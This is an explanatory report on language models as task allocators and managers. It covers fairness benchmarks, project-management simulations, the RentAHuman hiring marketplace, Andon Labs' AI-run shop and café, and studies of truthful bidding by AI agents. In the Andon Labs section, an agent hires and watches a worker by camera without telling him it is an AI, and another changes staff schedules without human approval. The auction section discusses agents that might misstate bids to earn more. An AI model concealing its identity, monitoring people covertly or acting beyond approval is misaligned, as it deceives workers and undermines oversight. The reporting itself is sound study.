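Collins and colleagues tested one decision at a time. A manager also has to divide many tasks among the same people, and a series of individually reasonable decisions can leave some of them with almost no work. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models would handle this. It counted workers with more tasks as better off, as freelancers paid by the job might be.

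The workers were 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. The researchers built 63 sequences of 50 questions in mathematics and factual research, and grouped the questions so that the same workers would tend to do well throughout a sequence. The allocator chose a worker for each question and could reassign the question after a wrong answer. The allocator could get more right answers by relying on the strongest workers, but the others would then receive few tasks.

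Shi and colleagues measured the return as the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depended on the length of the workers' answers. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of unequal incomes. If worker $j$ receives $x_j$ tasks, there are $n$ workers and the average is $\bar{x}$, it is

$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_j\sum_k|x_j-x_k|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

If four workers share 12 tasks equally, the Gini coefficient is 0. If they get 6, 3, 2 and 1, it is 0.33, and if one worker gets all 12, it is 0.75. The overall score is the return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. The researchers also scored some simple rules that don't use a language model.

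| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose the worker with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the workers with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best language model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the worst | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

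Choosing workers at random beat 15 of the 20 models, and giving each task to the worker with the fewest tasks beat all 20. But another rule, which spread the work among the six workers with the best returns, scored 17.01, lower than any model.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put productivity ahead of equality, but the models also seem to have been bad at getting productivity. They all distributed tasks less equally than random choice, yet the highest return any of them achieved was 69.46, little more than half of what a simple rule could get. One reason may be that the models started with a public rating of each worker. The models that rank highest on a popular chatbot leaderboard tended to follow these ratings more closely than the workers' actual results. The models also received only the three most recent rounds of history, which would have made it harder to learn who was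 doing well.

The overall score multiplies return by equality, so doubling the return makes up for halving equality. If the researchers had squared the return, the rule that chose the most productive workers would have beaten the rule that chose the least-used workers. A benchmark can therefore rank allocators only after someone decides how much weight to give equality.

Small changes to the instructions also altered the distribution. Limiting DeepSeek-V3's explanations to one sentence lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45 and raised its return. A company that shortens a model's answers to save money could unintentionally make the model's assignments less equal. In tests on ten of the models, threatening penalties for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered return by 6.26. Appealing to fairness as a value raised equality by only 0.02.

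These results date from October 2025, and the companies have since released newer models. The workers were programs that gain nothing from getting more work, so the benchmark shows how models distribute tasks but not how people would feel about the result.

### What people and models call fair

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared models with people, using problems from a 2007 experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. In that experiment, people decided how to divide items among others who valued them differently. Hosseini and Khanna gave each problem 100 times to four models from 2024 and asked for the fairest division. One problem had three items and 5 units of money.

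| | Value of item A | Value of item B | Value of item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Person 1 gets A, Person 2 gets B and Person 3 gets C, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. Giving the money to Person 2 makes all three shares worth 45, but Person 3 then envies Person 1, because A is worth 50 to her. Giving the money to Person 3 instead removes the envy but leaves the shares worth 45, 40 and 50.

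In the human experiment, 55 per cent of people chose the equal division and 13 per cent the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal division 8 times in 100 and Gemini 1.5 Pro twice, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did. In another problem, without money, about a third of people chose perfect equality, compared with one of the models' 400 answers. The models' stated method was to give items one at a time to people who valued them highly, which often produces a large total value or avoids envy but rarely makes the shares equal.

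When not asked to be fair, the models mostly maximised total value. Asking for fairness had a limited effect, and they still favoured efficiency more than people did. When Hosseini and Khanna specifically instructed the models to care about inequality, GPT-4o found the most equal division about 17 per cent of the time, and the other models almost never did.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when they could choose from a list of divisions. GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still picked it in less than 2 per cent of cases. GPT-4o and Claude had apparently struggled to find the equal division rather than rejected it. An employer could therefore have ordinary software generate possible rotas and a language model choose one. Whoever programmed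 the software would then have much of the power, since the model could choose only from the list.

Newer models still differ from people. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.6-Terra, asking about their own shares instead of other people's. In each problem, four pirates divided ten items, and the model had to say whether it would accept one pirate's share or rather swap. The study compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same problems.

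When the researchers asked whether shares were acceptable, people accepted 73 per cent of them and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 30 per cent. When the researchers asked whether to swap, people kept 31 per cent of shares and GPT-5.6-Terra kept 26 per cent. Much of the gap between people and the model therefore depended on which question the researchers asked.

The written reasoning of three other models helps to explain this. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total or whether another pirate had a better one. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A company that asks a model "Is this rota fair to Ben?" may therefore get an answer based on a different standard of fairness than if it asked "Would Ben rather have Ana's rota?"

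Strictness about fairness can harm the people a model is supposed to represent. A caseworker who lets a language model negotiate her share of cases might accept any share that met the maximin standard, but the model might hold out for an envy-free assignment, which may not exist. The models made trades that benefited both sides in more than 80 per cent of the cases where one was available, while people did so in fewer than half. But most models never agreed to a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, though some people did.

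Training the models on human answers didn't solve the problem. One small model improved partly by copying the most common answer, and another became much less accurate on questions about swapping. People often disagree about whether a share is fair, so a model that always gives the majority's answer is a poor substitute for consulting a workforce. The human data also came mainly from the United States and Canada and was about treasure, and people may judge unpleasant tasks differently.

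### Running a whole project

Masters and colleagues tested language models on a larger management job. Their simulator, Manager Agent Gym, gives a manager a project, a team and a stakeholder who set the goal. It models the project as a partially observable stochastic game, in which several parties act repeatedly, each with its own aims and an incomplete view of what is happening. The state of the project at any time is

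$$s=\langle G,W,C,X,U\rangle,$$

where $G$ is the network of tasks and the order they depend on, $W$ is the workers, $C$ is their messages, $X$ is the work produced so far and $U$ is the weights the stakeholder puts on goals such as cost, speed and quality. The manager may not know $U$ and has to infer it. At each step it can gather information, change the plan, or assign tasks and send messages.

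In October 2025, Masters and colleagues tested three managers based on GPT-5 on 20 simulated projects, such as a marketing campaign, a contract negotiation and a university accreditation. One chose the type of each action at random. Another reasoned about each action before taking it. The third assigned every task at the start and then left the team alone. Each manager ran each project five times. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

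| Manager | Goals met | Constraints kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasons at every step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigns everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that left the team alone met more of the goals than the one that reasoned at every step, and was much faster in 16 of the 20 projects. The step-by-step manager took 46.9 simulated hours on average, largely because work stopped while later tasks waited for people to finish earlier ones. It completed 80 per cent of the tasks in its plans but met less than a third of the goals, so evidently many of those tasks did little to achieve what the stakeholder wanted. However, it broke fewer constraints, particularly in projects with a lot of documentation.

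Choosing between the two managers again depends on how much constraints matter relative to goals. The step-by-step manager scored 0.114 higher on constraints and 0.189 lower on goals. Ignoring time, a stakeholder should prefer it only if a point on constraints is worth more than about 1.7 points on goals. That might be true for an accreditation, but probably not for a marketing campaign. Some constraints are legal requirements that a company may not trade away for any gain on goals, and even the step-by-step manager scored below 0.6 on constraints.

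GPT-5 planned in more detail than the older GPT-4.1, breaking tasks into smaller ones 14 times as often. GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and asked for updates. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would manage. A better model might reduce the tradeoff between speed and care, but someone would still have to decide what to give up when they conflict.

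Masters and colleagues reported five measures, none of which covers the burden on workers. The human workers were also simulated, so they could not get tired or resign.

### Giving people work to keep their skills

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a framework meant to protect the people who receive tasks as well as those who assign them. They define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility along with a task, so it should be clear who may decide what and who answers for the result. Contracts should compensate a worker if the allocator cancels a task halfway, and allow either side to renegotiate if circumstances change.

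The framework also addresses blame. When agents pass work down a chain, the person at the start can't check everyone further down. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that at certain points an agent must either accept full liability for what follows or stop and ask the person for new authority. They want to avoid a "moral crumple zone", in which an employee has no real control over a process but takes the blame when it fails.

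Parts of the framework conflict. The allocator should keep splitting a task until someone can verify each piece, which makes it easier to trust an unfamiliar worker. But people given a stream of small, closely checked pieces may feel micromanaged, which Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent. They suggest sometimes giving tasks to groups or working through human intermediaries, so that the software doesn't replace the relationships that hold a team together. They propose the framework without testing it in an experiment. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, the paper finds that none of the agent protocols it examined, including Google's own Agent2Agent, fully meets the requirements.

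One proposal is to give people some tasks that the AI could do better, so that they keep their skills. If AI does all the routine work, people handle only emergencies and unusual cases, but they lose the experience those cases require. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

An allocator that assigns work only by accuracy can make accuracy worse over time. Suppose an insurance employee is 5 points less accurate than an AI on simple claims and 3 points more accurate on complicated ones. The allocator gives the simple claims to the AI. The employee gets less practice and after a year is worse than the AI at complicated claims too, so the allocator reassigns those as well. Each assignment was correct given the accuracy figures at the time. Many of the models that Collins and colleagues tested would assign high-stakes projects by accuracy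 alone, although companies often have the greatest need on such projects for someone who can take over from the AI.

Letting employees practise can lead to more mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 95 per cent of claims right and the employee 85 per cent. If the allocator gives the employee 50 of every 1,000 claims for practice, this causes five extra mistakes. Suppose also that the AI fails seriously once in every 1,000 claims, and that practice raises the employee's chance of coping from 50 to 80 per cent. Practice then reduces total harm if a badly handled failure does more harm than about 17 ordinary mistakes. A company could easily get these estimates wrong, but making them would at least require it to decide openly how much to value the employee's skill.

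The choice of practice tasks also matters. Routine claims may teach an employee little about rare failures, and a customer might object to getting a less accurate decision to help train an employee. The company could reduce the harm to customers by having the AI check the employee's decisions afterwards. The tasks have to be real work that the employee can learn from, or they will become another burden.

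*HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) builds fatigue and loss of skill into an allocator's reward. Its simulation covers software engineering and manufacturing, and offers five ways to divide a task, from human work alone to full automation. Rules first remove the options that the organisation forbids, and a learning program then chooses among the rest. In the manufacturing simulation, stricter rules sometimes both improved performance and reduced fatigue, though no level of strictness was best everywhere. The researchers chose the formulas for how simulated workers tire and lose skill, so the effects might differ in a real factory.

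### Who sets the weight on fairness

Masters and colleagues propose including fairness in the manager's objective. In its simplest form, this would work like the penalty for unequal burdens in the example of Ana and Ben, with a weight $\lambda$ on some measure of unfairness. Somebody has to choose both the weight and the measure.

In Manager Agent Gym, the stakeholder sets the weights. The stakeholder wants the project finished and may never meet the workers, and so could be tempted to set $\lambda$ close to zero. The workers could be tempted to set it too high, since the stakeholder would bear the delay. The two sides could negotiate a figure through a union or works council, and a law could set a minimum. Another option is to replace the weight with a limit, as the designers of the Michigan child-welfare mechanism did. Someone still has to choose the limit, but workers can understand "nobody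 works more than two weekends a month" more easily than $\lambda=0.3$.

Even if everyone agrees on how much weight to give fairness, a poor measure of it can lead to unfair assignments. Shi and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient from the number of tasks each worker received, so ten five-minute tasks and ten five-hour tasks count as equal shares. Measuring hours would still miss how unpleasant the tasks are. To account for that, the manager needs reports from the workers, who would be tempted to exaggerate, as Ben was.

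Unlike a conventional optimiser, a language model may not use the weights it is given. If it is told to "give fairness a weight of 0.3", its choices may imply some other weight. When Hosseini and Khanna told models to take inequality into account, the models mostly failed to find the most equal division. An employer can avoid this problem by using the language model only to describe the tasks and estimate how long they will take, and having an ordinary program assign them using a written formula. Pelechano and colleagues take a similar approach with a system that scores each task on five features, such as repetitiveness and ambiguity, and combines the scores using weights that anyone in the organisation can read. Someone would still need to check the estimates, because if the language model underestimated the effort of calming angry customers, the program would overload whoever did that work.

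If a language model does make the assignments, a company can measure its effective weights with Collins and colleagues' method. Their first experiment required 12,600 answers from each model, which the company could collect automatically before every upgrade. It could also test the model on real decisions, changing one figure at a time. Suppose the company wants 30 points of dislike to offset 10 points of accuracy. If the model switches workers only when dislike reaches 70, it gives dislike less than half the intended weight.

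The test has to use the company's actual wording and stakes labels, because both can change the result. Han and colleagues also recommend that a model report which standard of fairness it applied. This would help catch misunderstandings, but Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer. A model might write that it had considered Ben's workload but give him the task for another reason.

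The employer would therefore also have to check the results by adding up each worker's hours and unpleasant tasks over several months. Workers or their representatives should be able to do the same, since an employer that benefits from a low weight on fairness has little reason to look for one. They would need records of who got which task and of the date each time the model or its instructions changed. Without those dates, Maya might notice that she no longer writes reports but be unable to connect this to a software upgrade.

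## People hired through a marketplace for AI agents

Collins and colleagues' experiments used hypothetical employees, but AI agents can hire real people on RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the start-up investor's profile of the company, lists jobs such as taking photos in shops, picking up supplies and recording household chores to train robots.

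### How an agent hires someone

A job on RentAHuman has four stages. The requester describes the task and sets the place, the budget and the proof it needs. The requester or its AI agent then chooses a person. The person does the task and sends the proof. If the requester approves, it releases the payment from escrow. Software can handle the whole process. According to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, agents can search profiles, post tasks, message applicants, book workers and pay into escrow by card or in a digital currency.

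In the auctions described earlier, workers state their own costs and may exaggerate them. In this marketplace, the requester sets the price of a posted task, so an applicant can't raise the pay by claiming that the work is hard. Problems can arise later, when the agent has to judge whether the worker did the task and the worker has to trust the agent to pay.

### Profiles, places and completed tasks

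In December 2026 the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but that number is a poor measure of how many people work there. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), for example, was written by a lawyer who signed up mostly out of curiosity.

The number of tasks is much smaller. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads soon after the launch, but Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the public listings on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* and found only 303. The site had probably counted places rather than listings, since a single listing can offer hundreds of places, for example to people who will each follow the same social media account.

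| February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, according to the site | 539,000 |
| Places for workers in the public listings | 12,049 |
| Public listings | 303 |
| Listings marked as completed | 37 |
| Completed listings that showed a filled place | 2 |

There were about 45 registered people for every place, and requesters had filled at most about 2.5 per cent of the places. Some requesters may have closed their listings without updating them, and others may have taken the work without paying. One of the two researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as the listing required and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Escrow can't protect people who do the work before anyone has hired them. A journalist who tried the site that month earned nothing in two days (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

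### What listings ask workers to prove

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) studied what workers have to reveal or do so that a requester can check their work. The audit began with 981 listings collected on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. YeckehZaare kept 779 after removing advertisements, offers of services and posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything.

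Two people read each listing independently and recorded whether it contained any of 13 requirements. A third settled their disagreements.

| Requirement | Share of the 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation or description | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Link | 29.7% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of the worker's account on another site | 24.4% |
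| Screenshot | 20.3% |
| Repeated checks on separate occasions | 19.4% |
| Public post | 15.8% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |
| Receipt or other financial proof | 10.3% |
| Phone call or text | 5.5% |

YeckehZaare also gave each listing a score from 0 to 5. The listing's most exposing requirement sets a base score of up to 4. The listing gains a point for asking for more than one kind of evidence, a point for combining physical action with proof or repeated checks, and a point for requiring a public post or the use of an account. A task that sends someone to a shop and asks for a photo and proof of location has a base score of 4 and gains two points, but its total is capped at 5.

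By this measure, 56.2 per cent of the listings were in the two highest classes. The figure depends partly on YeckehZaare's ranking of the requirements, which has not been tested with workers. A listing that asks only for proof of identity scores 4 and one that asks only for a video scores 3, but some people would rather show an identity card than film their home. The high-scoring listings also had little in common, with 154 different combinations of requirements among 438 listings.

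Some of these requirements aren't extra work. If a client wants a picture of a glacier, the photo is both the product and the proof, and the coders did not distinguish between the two. The audit also covers only what requesters advertised, and they had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. Some of the site's searches also failed, so the sample doesn't reliably represent the whole market.

### Who pays for checking

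An AI agent that hires someone to put up posters can't walk down the street to check them, as a shop owner could. It has only the data it receives, so it has to get someone to supply evidence of the work, and the easiest person to ask is the worker.

Suppose an agent pays $20 for putting up ten posters, which takes half an hour. It also asks for a photo of each poster, and another set three days later to show that they are still up. The photos and the second trip take 40 minutes, so the worker's pay falls from $40 an hour to about $17. If one worker in ten would otherwise take the money and do nothing, requiring the photos saves the agent's owner an average of $2 a job, but it costs the worker $10 if their time is worth $15 an hour.

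An agent that considered only its owner's money would demand the proof, because asking for it takes only a line of text, while an allocator that weighed the burden on both sides would do without it. A model makes the same kind of hidden trade-off when it neglects whether people enjoy their work.

Competition could correct this if workers refused the job unless it paid $10 more, because the proof would then no longer be worth asking for. But workers would have to notice the requirement in time and have other tasks to choose from. Software can't yet reliably find such requirements for them. YeckehZaare's key-phrase search caught only about 10 per cent of the listings in which people had found a demand for proof of identity. And with so many people registered, a requester can easily replace anyone who refuses. In the audit, listings with higher scores had slightly fewer applications per place,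 but the difference disappeared after YeckehZaare allowed for how long each listing had been online.

Proof can also help workers. Someone who has a dated photo of every poster can more easily dispute an agent's mistaken conclusion that the work wasn't done. Listing the checks beside the price and paying for the time they take would be fairer.

### Do agents demand more than people do?

Of the 779 listings, 676 were labeled as coming from a human requester, 72 as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". If the labels are right, people post most of the tasks on this marketplace, which was built for AI agents.

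But the labels may be wrong. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings had arrived through channels meant for software, and the site labelled all of them "human". A person can use those channels too, and a program can operate the ordinary website, so nobody outside the company, including the workers, can tell how many requesters are agents.

YeckehZaare found at least one of three requirements (physical action, proof of location or repeated checks) in 75.0 per cent of the listings labelled as coming from agents and 55.3 per cent of those labelled human. This comparison only suggests a hypothesis for a later study to test, because YeckehZaare chose the requirements after looking at the data. The 72 agent-labelled listings also came from just 20 displayed names, so a few busy requesters could account for much of the difference.

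The kind of work matters as well. Research fieldwork, such as going somewhere to record what is there, made up 30 of the 72 agent listings (42 per cent) but only 7.8 per cent of the human ones. All 30 met the test. When fieldwork was excluded, the difference between agent and human listings was small enough to be due to chance.

Even a confirmed difference would be weak evidence about how hard it is to check work. Agents required physical action in 75.0 per cent of their listings, the same share that met the combined test, so the other two requirements added nothing to the agents' figure. Agents may hire people for physical jobs simply because agents have no bodies. The evidence is mixed on the requirements closer to verification. Agents asked for photos more often (56.9 per cent of listings, against 35.1) but for proof of location less often (2.8 per cent, against 11.7). People who hire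 strangers in other cities can't see the work either, and the two groups' shares of high scores were almost the same, at 58.3 and 55.9 per cent.

### Shops and cafés with an AI manager

Some agents employ people for longer than a single task. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff.

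Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, which the agent Luna wrote 13 days after the shop opened, lists changes to employees' schedules among the decisions that no human had approved beforehand. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna had earlier got the shop ready for its opening day but forgotten to schedule anyone to work. Ordinary scheduling software would have prevented this if its constraints required someone on every shift.

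Luna was also slow to act on its own rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It warned the employee and arranged extra training, but the lateness continued. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

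Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". The case is weak evidence that AI managers are kind, because Luna's patience came partly from forgetting. It also does not show that Luna would dismiss someone without being prompted, since the company's question hinted at the answer. Leniency towards one employee can also burden another, who has to look after the shop until the late one arrives.

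Andon Labs' staff have protections that people on RentAHuman lack. The company legally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). A human also makes the final decision on a dismissal, much as EU law requires when a platform closes a rider's account.

Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm on similar lines. Its AI manager, Mona, advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of what the staff had to deal with. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the baristas had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called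 the "Hall of Shame". Correcting a manager that can't see the kitchen had become part of their job, but a count of the tasks Mona assigned would leave out this work.

A camera can spare workers some of this effort, but it reduces their privacy. In *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Andon Labs describes how its office agent, Bengt, hired a man called Vadim to assemble a gym. Bengt gave him instructions by phone and watched his progress by camera, so it could check the work without asking for photos. It paid ten times the minimum wage. But it didn't tell Vadim that it was an AI or that it was watching, and the company considers both omissions mistakes. Vadim said afterwards that he had guessed from the voice on the phone that Bengt was an AI, and he had no complaints.

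### How people feel about taking work from an algorithm

The best evidence on this is older and comes from a more conventional workplace. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers collected products from shelves according to lists. The researchers randomly chose half of the workers to get their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, while the rest got theirs from a person. Both groups' lists followed the same rule.

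Workers who dealt with the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation. If ratings followed a bell curve, their average rating would be higher than 84 per cent of the ratings in the other group. The workers who dealt with the machine also picked products 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results.

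The machine was no fairer than the person, since both followed the same rule. Workers may have suspected the person of saving the easy lists for friends. An employer could benefit from workers' trust in a machine even if its algorithm favoured some of them, so high ratings for fairness can't replace a check of who gets which tasks.

The warehouse machine only handed out lists, but many newer systems also watch people while they work, and this seems to change how people feel. YeckehZaare cites research in which gig workers whom algorithms monitored more closely reported less trust and more concern about privacy. According to Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, one man who took work through RentAHuman complained that "these incessant messages from an AI employer gave me the ick". An employee at Luna's shop, whose manager mostly left him alone, told Pirate Wires, in *The first human fired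 by AI*, that it was the easiest job he had ever had.

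## AI agents that bid for tasks: do they report truthfully?

On RentAHuman, the requester sets the price and a person can accept or decline the job. When AI agents compete for tasks, the allocator often asks each agent what the task would cost or how likely the agent is to succeed, then compares the answers. An agent can answer falsely because it misjudges itself, imitates people, or is acting strategically.

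Suppose an agent could repair a piece of software with $6 of computing time but asks for $8. It may have misjudged the job and expect it to cost $8. It may be imitating people, who usually add a margin when they quote a price, even if the auction's rules make a margin pointless. Or it may have worked out that it earns more by asking for $8. Records of past jobs would help an agent estimate costs better, and a clearer explanation of the rules might stop it from imitating people. An agent that overbids to earn more already understands the rules, so the allocator has to change them to make truthful bids earn the most.

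An allocator that receives a bid of $8 can't tell from the bid alone whether the agent misjudged the figure or misstated it deliberately. In an experiment, researchers can rule out misjudgement by telling the agent exactly what winning is worth to it. They can then vary the rules so that lying benefits the agent in some cases but not in others. An agent that gives false figures only when lying benefits it is probably being strategic, while one that does so even when honesty is its best policy is probably making a mistake.

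### Correcting overconfident bids

In Agora, the auction system that Zhou and colleagues built, a model bids its confidence rather than a price. It reads a description of one step of a problem and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how confident it is that it can do the step correctly. The system corrects this number, weighs it against cost and picks the model with the highest score.

The correction is needed because the models were overconfident. Zhou and colleagues compared how confident six models said they were with how often they were right. The average gap was 22 percentage points for a version of Grok 4.1 and 36 points for Qwen3-14B.

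Correcting such figures is called calibration. Suppose one model reports 95 per cent confidence but gets only 60 per cent of similar steps right, while another reports 80 per cent and gets 78 per cent right. An auction would choose the first model based on the reported figures, but the second after calibration. Agora's calibrator groups similar tasks and uses public benchmarks to learn how stated confidence relates to success in each group. The system can keep adjusting if a software test or similar check can be run on the finished work. Calibration reduced Grok's gap from 22 points to 2.

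The table shows the percentage of correct answers in five tests.

| Test | One strong model | Auction without calibration | Auction with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
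| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

Without calibration, the auction did worse than the single model in four of the five tests. When several bidders estimate their own ability, the highest estimate is often the most exaggerated, which economists call the winner's curse. Calibration helped least in scientific programming, probably because the calibrator was trained on programming contests instead. The result for competition mathematics is based on only 30 questions.

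Agora pays its models nothing, so these tests measure misjudgement and provide little evidence about strategic misreporting. If owners earned money for each step their models won, they would want the models to sound more confident. Calibration would detect a model that always added ten points to its confidence, because the pattern would appear in its record. But an owner could have the model report low confidence while the calibrator was learning and inflated confidence afterwards, a change that only continued checking of results would reveal.

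An allocator can also rely less on agents' own reports. According to its abstract, *IEMAS* guarantees "truthful capability reporting" through VCG payments, but the analysis covers only clients, who might exaggerate how much they value a fast answer. It assumes agents' costs are honest, because the platform counts the text each agent processes and predicts its cost, speed and quality from past jobs. These counts don't show what the text cost the owner to produce, so an owner could still set an inflated price.

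### Bidding when honesty is the best policy

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a sealed-bid auction in which the highest of three bidders wins and pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey showed that honest bidding is the best policy under this rule. The researchers told each bidder how much the item was worth to it, and ran 30 trials with each of two fairly small Meta models.

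| | Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner bid its true value of 90 | 1 of 30 trials | 30 of 30 trials |
| Range of winning bids | 75 to 100 | 90 every time |
| Item went to the bidder who valued it most | 30 of 30 trials | 30 of 30 trials |

The older model's errors did no harm because the next bidder in the test valued the item at only 65. Any bid from 75 to 100 would have beaten an honest bid of 65, and the winner would have paid the same price. Against a rival who valued the item at 80, a model that bid 75 would have missed a purchase worth making. A company that checked only who won would have seen no difference between the two models.

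Thirty honest bids out of 30 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that bid dishonestly 9 per cent of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of producing that result. The trials also provide little evidence of how Llama 4 Scout would bid with other values. Albayaydh and Zhao found that their first run had understated the model's honesty, because their software had read the first number in each answer as the bid instead of the last.

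In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) used the same kind of auction with values from $0 to $49. They chose four older models, released between May 2024 and March 2025, because they still made enough mistakes to study. All four bid too little on average. The researchers also tried an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises step by step and each bidder only decides whether to stay in or leave.

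| | Average bid below true value, sealed bids | Average bid below true value, ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

The models wrote a short plan before each bid, most often to bid just below the true value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in an ordinary auction, where the winner pays their own bid. In this auction the winner does not, so bidding low only risks losing. The models seem to have carried over familiar advice from ordinary auctions. People in experiments with this type of auction usually bid too much, so the models were not copying human behavior.

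Such habits can send the item to the wrong bidder when different models compete. If Gemma bids for someone who values an item at $30 and Claude bids for someone who values it at $26, their average errors would produce bids of $24.70 and $25.50. Claude's client would win despite valuing the item less. The models in these experiments were buyers. An agent selling its work would make the corresponding mistake by asking for more than the task costs, and so lose tasks it should have won.

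### Making the safe choice easier to see

The ascending clock auction has the same best strategy and the same result as the sealed auction, but the strategy is easier to find. A bidder in the sealed auction has to consider how each possible bid would fare against every combination of rival bids, while a bidder in the clock auction only has to compare the current price with its own value.

The same method would work for hiring if the price fell instead of rising. In the example of Ana and Ben, the allocator could start at 8 for the checking task and lower the price step by step. Ana would leave when the price fell below 5, and Ben would get the task for about 5, as in the sealed auction. At each step he would only have to decide whether he would still do the work for that amount.

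Zhu and colleagues also tested whether extra instructions could help models submitting sealed bids. The errors below include both overbids and underbids.

| Added to the instructions | Average error without it | Average error with it |
|---|---|---|
| A description of what happens if you win or lose | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A statement that your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
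| A request to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| A request to think about the other bidders | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| A request to act as someone who dislikes risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Telling the models a useful fact about the rules worked better than asking them to think harder. Bidders in an ordinary auction need to think about their rivals, so asking for more thought may have strengthened the wrong habit. The evidence for the two helpful texts is fairly strong if they are tested alone, but it falls just short of the usual standard after correcting for all twenty texts the researchers tried.

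The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether the help had worked. Bids improved after the statement about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans that followed it repeated its point. Asking the models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2 to 43 per cent, but the bids hardly changed.

The more capable models already bid close to their true values, so these aids had little to correct. A separate model read the plans and found that 45 per cent of those from the more capable models included an explanation of why honest bidding is safe, compared with 2.7 per cent of those from the four older models. Models may therefore imitate ordinary bidding less as they improve, at least in auctions as well known as this one.

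### Ranking jobs instead of naming a price

Some allocators ask workers to rank the available jobs, then match workers to jobs by a fixed rule, without using money. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five such rules on GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025 version). Five agents applied for five places, and each knew everyone's preferences. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, model, set of preferences and story.

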